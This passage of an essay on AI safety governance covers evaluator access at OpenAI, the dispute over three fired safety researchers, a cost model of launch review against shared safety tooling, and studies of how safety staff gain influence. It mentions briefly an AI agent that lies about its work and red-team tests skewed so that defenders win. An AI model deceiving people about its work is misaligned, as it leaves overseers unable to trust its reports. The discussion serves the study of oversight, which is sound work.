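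Refusing payment removes the pressure that Andersen faced. But OpenAI's control over access can create similar pressure, because Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a broader assessment and OpenAI will decide what Transluce sees. The right to publish refusals is a partial remedy, since it makes refusing slightly embarrassing for OpenAI. The restriction on unreleased models is more serious, because the July 2026 incident involved one. Findings about unreleased models will go to the directors but not to the public.

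Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside the company for four months. But NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts these six, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with something awkward to say is unlikely to want the company involved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

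In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. He adds that one assessor, Goodfire, will mainly provide findings that OpenAI's researchers can use for improvements, which looks to him a lot like contract work. That work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it makes Goodfire more a helper than a judge, so OpenAI shouldn't count it as a fully independent check.

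### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said on October 1 that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three published a letter to the company's safety committees that gave their own account of each case.

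Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

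Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny being the source of a news article about OpenAI's Astra model.

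OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

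The case is weak evidence about enabling. None of the three says that OpenAI dismissed them for refusing to approve a launch, or that helping product teams had made them less willing to object. A company can dismiss a gatekeeper as easily as someone who builds tools, and sometimes more easily, because product teams will miss the person who maintains their classifier.

The case does show how vulnerable safety staff are to rules about information. Their work involves passing on sensitive findings, often to outsiders, and in a new kind of investigation the rules may change every week. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies while Korbak was applying them. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's claim that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't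 sent the board a memo about security.

The dismissals could also discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, because colleagues who can't see the evidence know only that two people who did so are gone. OpenAI's leaders told staff that they "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and that they don't dismiss people for raising concerns. That written assurance is useful, but it doesn't specify what employees may tell METR.

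The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI chose METR as one of four organisations in November, so the first fear proved wrong. Access was narrower than Altman had promised, though no public evidence connects this to the dismissals.

A company can't promise safety staff immunity from dismissal, because some may leak secrets. But it can publish a rule on what they may share with approved evaluators, and give written reasons when it dismisses a safety employee. It can also have directors review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect, unless the person is an immediate security risk. The review would delay some justified dismissals by a week or two, but remaining staff would know that someone other than the offended executive had looked at the case.

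Employees also need somewhere to take a concern that their managers reject. In a 2024 letter reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, current and former staff of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible colleagues. The law doesn't include outside evaluators among those recipients, so it might not have protected a researcher in Korbak's position who talked to METR.

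## Choosing the mix and measuring influence

A safety team with secure pay and its own budget still has to divide its time between reviewing launches and building shared components. A simple calculation can help it decide how, although most of the numbers will be guesses.

### What a gate and a paved road are worth

For an average launch, a gate is worth

(1 − b) × p × d × L − C

where p is the chance of a serious flaw and L is the loss it would cause. The gate prevents that loss only if the launch goes through review and the review works. So b is the share of launches that bypass the gate, and d is the chance that reviewers find the flaw and get it fixed. C is the cost of review and delay, averaged over all launches.

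A paved road is worth

a × r × p × L − K

where a is the share of launches that use it, r is the share of flaws it prevents in those launches, and K is its cost per launch, including upkeep.

At a hypothetical company, 30% of launches bypass review, and reviewers catch and fix 60% of serious flaws in the rest. Review costs an average of $50,000 across all launches, mostly through delay. The company's paved road costs $4,200 per launch, and 80% of launches use it. One common flaw, an agent with access to too many files, appears in 2% of launches and does $10 million of damage. The road prevents half of these flaws. A rare flaw, such as a dangerous ability nobody expected, appears in one launch in 1,000 and does $1 billion of damage. The road prevents only a tenth of those, because its builders didn't know what to guard against.

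For the common flaw, the gate prevents 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.6 × $10 million = $84,000 of expected loss per launch. Subtracting the $50,000 cost leaves $34,000.

| Value per launch | Common flaw | Rare, severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | $34,000 | $370,000 |
| Paved road alone | $75,800 | $75,800 |
| Adding a gate to an existing road | $400 | $336,400 |
| Adding a road to an existing gate | $42,200 | $42,200 |

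Once the road has removed 40% of the common flaws, a full review of those launches barely breaks even. But a quick review that costs an average of $10,000 per launch and catches only 30% of the remaining flaws in the launches it covers would still be worth about $15,000 per launch. The reviewers could then spend the time they save on launches that might have the rare flaw, where a full review is worth far more than it costs.

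The figures for adding reviewers to a road, or a road to reviewers, are based on the assumption that the two miss flaws independently. In practice a road tends to remove the easy flaws, so reviewers may find the rest harder to spot. A full review of common flaws could then easily cost more money than it saves.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas' biggest omission is that some harm can't be undone. They treat a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 million. That works for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because the losses average out. But a company with 200 such launches a year has about an 18% chance of at least one disaster, and the benefits of its other launches don't compensate the people who die in it. For irreversible harm, the company should first decide what chance of disaster it will accept, then use the formulas to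 choose among ways of staying below it.

The formula for the gate also assumes that dangerous launches bypass review no more often than safe ones, though teams with dangerous launches have more to gain from avoiding it. If 60% of the flawed launches bypass the gate, its value falls to $190,000 for the rare flaw, and it loses $2,000 for the common one. The gate for rare flaws would stop paying for itself only if about 92% of the flawed launches bypassed it.

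Whose losses count matters more. If the company would pay only a tenth of the $1 billion and the public would bear the rest, the company loses $8,000 per launch by having the gate for rare flaws. The result is the same if the true chance of the flaw is one in 10,000, and for a new hazard nobody has the data to tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. An executive who doubts the value of a gate may therefore have the arithmetic right. The safety team will have to argue about the company's responsibility to outsiders, or rely on a law that makes the company pay for their losses.

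The value of d also depends on the safety team's power. A d of 60% could mean that reviewers find 80% of flaws and get three-quarters of those fixed. If they lose their veto and get only half of what they find fixed, d falls to 40%, and the gate for common flaws is worth $6,000 instead of $34,000. Getting flaws fixed therefore deserves as much attention as finding them.

### What wins and loses influence in practice

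Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on "responsible AI", a label companies use for work on matters such as fairness, transparency and safety. They came from 19 organisations, and most of the interviews took place in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone and 11 did the work as volunteers. Most commonly, their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from catastrophic press coverage. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. One circulated screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to build support.

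For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, including 21 who worked on AI ethics. Product teams were mostly friendly, but often became less so when advice threatened a launch date. Ethics staff did better when product teams consulted them at the design stage, when their tools were easy to use, and when they had allies among managers. One ethics worker described her work as making better products and very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics".

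The interviewees lost influence when they had no authority to require changes and when they couldn't express a harm in the numbers that executives tracked. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on, so people could apparently lose goodwill through no fault of their own. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left a company partly because he expected to have to call for a launch to be stopped and lacked the seniority or protection to do so safely.

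Ali and colleagues found that product managers held much of the power because they controlled time and money. But when Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, the managers described their role more modestly. They saw themselves as upholding standards that executives had set. They felt able to protect private data or question a model's limits, but not to delay a launch without their superiors' backing. A safety team that has persuaded a product manager may therefore still need to persuade the manager's boss.

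In the survey, 14.2% of respondents had done adversarial testing or red-teaming. The odds were about 14 times higher where the employer had a policy on generative AI, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 4% of respondents without a policy had done such testing, the result would imply that about 38% of those with one had, or roughly nine times the rate. The estimate is imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done this testing, and companies that care about safety may be more likely both to write policies and to test. Still, Smith and colleagues found a link between executives' commitment and action for all eight practices they examined.

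One interviewee assumed that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible, given how much bureaucracy a product went through. Anyone who knows about a gate can make the same assumption. If product managers take less care because they expect reviewers to catch everything, the gate loses some of its benefit.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review, covering 161 studies published up to August 2025. Companies had created more specialised responsible AI jobs and adopted more tools than in earlier years, yet more than 120 of the studies reported that the work had low priority. Pointing to existing and expected regulation was a powerful way to get it funded. Appeals to profit also worked, but several studies warned that they tended to produce superficial compliance.

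That warning can be right even though talking about product quality has worked, because safety and quality overlap only partly. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so a safety team can honestly call the lying a quality problem. But a model that gives a terrorist excellent chemistry advice is working well by the standard of quality, so a team that has only argued from quality will have no argument against it.

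Most of this research records what people say about their own influence. Interviews were by far the most common method, and only two of the 161 studies reported controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements. Frontier AI companies have been studied little, so their safety staff may have more or less influence than these interviewees did.

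### Goodwill first, or a veto while one is available?

A new safety team could spend two years building useful tools before asking for a veto. By then product teams would trust its judgement and it would know which launches were worth stopping, but it might have missed its best chance to get the veto. Executives who are happy with a helpful team have little reason to give it the power to block launches. They are more likely to agree soon after a scandal, or while they need something from a regulator.

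In 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed it. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. When directors make safety and security decisions, they must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit that oversees the company can halt a model's release. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who don't also sit on the company's board. One of them must be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee keeps its authority to review OpenAI's safety practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

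Goodwill from product teams would not have produced these terms. But the terms gave the power to directors, who will need safety staff to tell them when to use it.

A gate that a company accepts under pressure can also change later. Ha (2025) explains in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* that Meta's privacy reviews go back to a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. Thirteen years later, according to NPR, Meta was planning to automate most of these reviews, which people inside the company saw as a win for product developers. The agreement outlasted the original controversy, but it didn't guarantee that people would do the reviews. A safety team that can write its own gate into a rule should specify who reviews, what they must see, and who must approve any change to the process.

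On balance, a team should take a veto when it can get one, because that chance tends to come only after a scandal, while the team can build goodwill at almost any time. A veto over every launch would be too much, because a team of six couldn't review them all promptly. A veto over only the few launches that could do severe or irreversible harm is easier to defend after the scandal fades, and it leaves the team time to build tools. The team can draft the veto's wording before a scandal happens.

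Deng and colleagues found that companies often create roles and policies because they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. The best time for a safety team to ask for these may therefore be when executives first start to worry about a bill, rather than after it passes.

In a workshop Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could overrule. Groups also warned that it is hard to decide which reforms to make first because they depend on each other. For instance, employees won't speak frankly at a meeting about the company's values unless they have protection from retaliation. Goodwill and a veto also support each other. Product managers have more reason to consult early with someone who could stop them, and early consultation makes a veto less likely to be needed.

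### Six measures and how they mislead

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), shows how hard it is to measure this work. They interviewed 17 people and found that eight of their organisations had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could decide whether a project went ahead. Some counted approvals, problems caught before release or overdue fixes, but no interviewee could say what number would count as success.

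One organisation in the finance sector judged its board by the absence of public failures. This measure is almost useless for rare hazards. If a company makes 48 high-risk launches a year and one in 1,000 would end in disaster, it has a 95% chance of a year without a disaster even with no review at all. Safety staff are also vulnerable because their successes are hard to see. One interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that safety staff were often among the first to lose their jobs.

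Each of these measures is more useful with a second one beside it.

| Measure | How it misleads | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Launches changed | Reviewers can raise the count with trivial requests, or take credit for changes that were coming anyway | The plan before the safety team saw it, and how serious the hazard was |
| Refusals upheld | Reviewers may refuse only when they expect to win | Objections that reviewers considered and dropped |
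| Review time | Approving everything unread is very fast | Serious flaws that appear after approval |
| Adoption | Teams may have no choice, or may install a tool and ignore its results | How often the hazard still occurs |
| Bypass rate | It includes only known cases, so it rises when detection improves | Random checks of the release log |
| How early the team hears of a launch | Product teams may invite reviewers early and ignore them | Design changes made before the formal review |

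Counting recommendations would be a worse measure of influence than any of these. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out.

Written rules are a poor substitute for a record of refusals when measuring a safety team's influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for how clearly it sets out its decisions to release or hold back a model. That score is useful, but a company could get 100% and still overrule every objection from its safety team.

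The average review time can hide the delays that matter. If nine harmless launches each take a day to review and a risky one takes 41 days, the average is five days. The product manager who waited 41 days is most likely to look for a way around the next review, so the safety team should report its slowest reviews as well as the average.

Early consultation may be the most informative of the six measures, because advice is easiest to follow before anyone has built anything. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several ideas for AI products at once and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds. Rejecting an idea at this stage takes little time, and it never appears in a count of refused launches. A safety team can record when it first heard of each project and when the design became hard to change. If the first date usually comes after the second, the team is mostly reviewing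 decisions that others have already made.

The safety team could also test whether early advice works by offering a design consultation to a random half of the product teams with medium-risk launches, then comparing how many serious flaws reviewers found in each group. With only a few dozen launches, the result would be rough, but it would still be better evidence than asking people whether they found the consultation helpful.

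### When a team refuses nothing

Suppose reviewers used to object to one high-risk launch in eight. A quarter with 12 such launches and no objections means little, since it would happen by chance about one time in five. A year with 48 such launches and no objections would happen by chance less than one time in 500. Something has changed, but you can't tell from the count whether product teams have become more careful or reviewers have given up.

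Reviewers may give up because someone more senior has made the desired result clear. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven said that testing began after the software was built, when serious problems would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the attacking team should let the defenders win, to save trouble later. A report from that test might have made the product look safe.

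A lack of reported problems can also mean that nobody asked the team to look for them. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who said ethical problems "rarely surface" there because it was well managed. He had never consulted the company's fairness team, and academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

If a safety team refuses no launches because it is succeeding, early plans will differ from what shipped, and product managers will be able to explain which hazards they removed and why. If reviewers have instead given in to pressure to approve, their first drafts will probably be harsher than their final reports, or the same unfixed problem will appear in one approval after another. The head of the safety team can also ask each reviewer privately about the last objection they decided not to make. A reviewer who can't think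 of one may be working with excellent product teams, but if several name the same executive as the reason they held back, that executive is the problem.

Someone outside the team can re-examine 20 approved launches without seeing the original decisions. If the outsider would have stopped four of them, the team needs to explain why it didn't. Outside assessments of AI companies could eventually include this kind of review, though GovAI notes that the first pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI were limited in scope.

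A more direct test is to submit a fake launch with a serious flaw, with the agreement of a senior executive who will make sure it never ships. Reviewers who approve it either missed the flaw, in which case they need better training or more time, or kept quiet about it, in which case the company should find out who they were afraid of. The company should run such tests rarely and explain them afterwards, because reviewers who suspect that every request is a trick will waste time on harmless ones.

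The person who gives final approval may have stopped paying attention. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists questions to put to that person, including what the downsides of declining or delaying would be, what they probably misjudged if the decision turns out to be unsafe six months later, and which claims in the safety case could be removed without changing the decision. An executive who would approve the launch whichever claims were removed isn't relying on the safety case.
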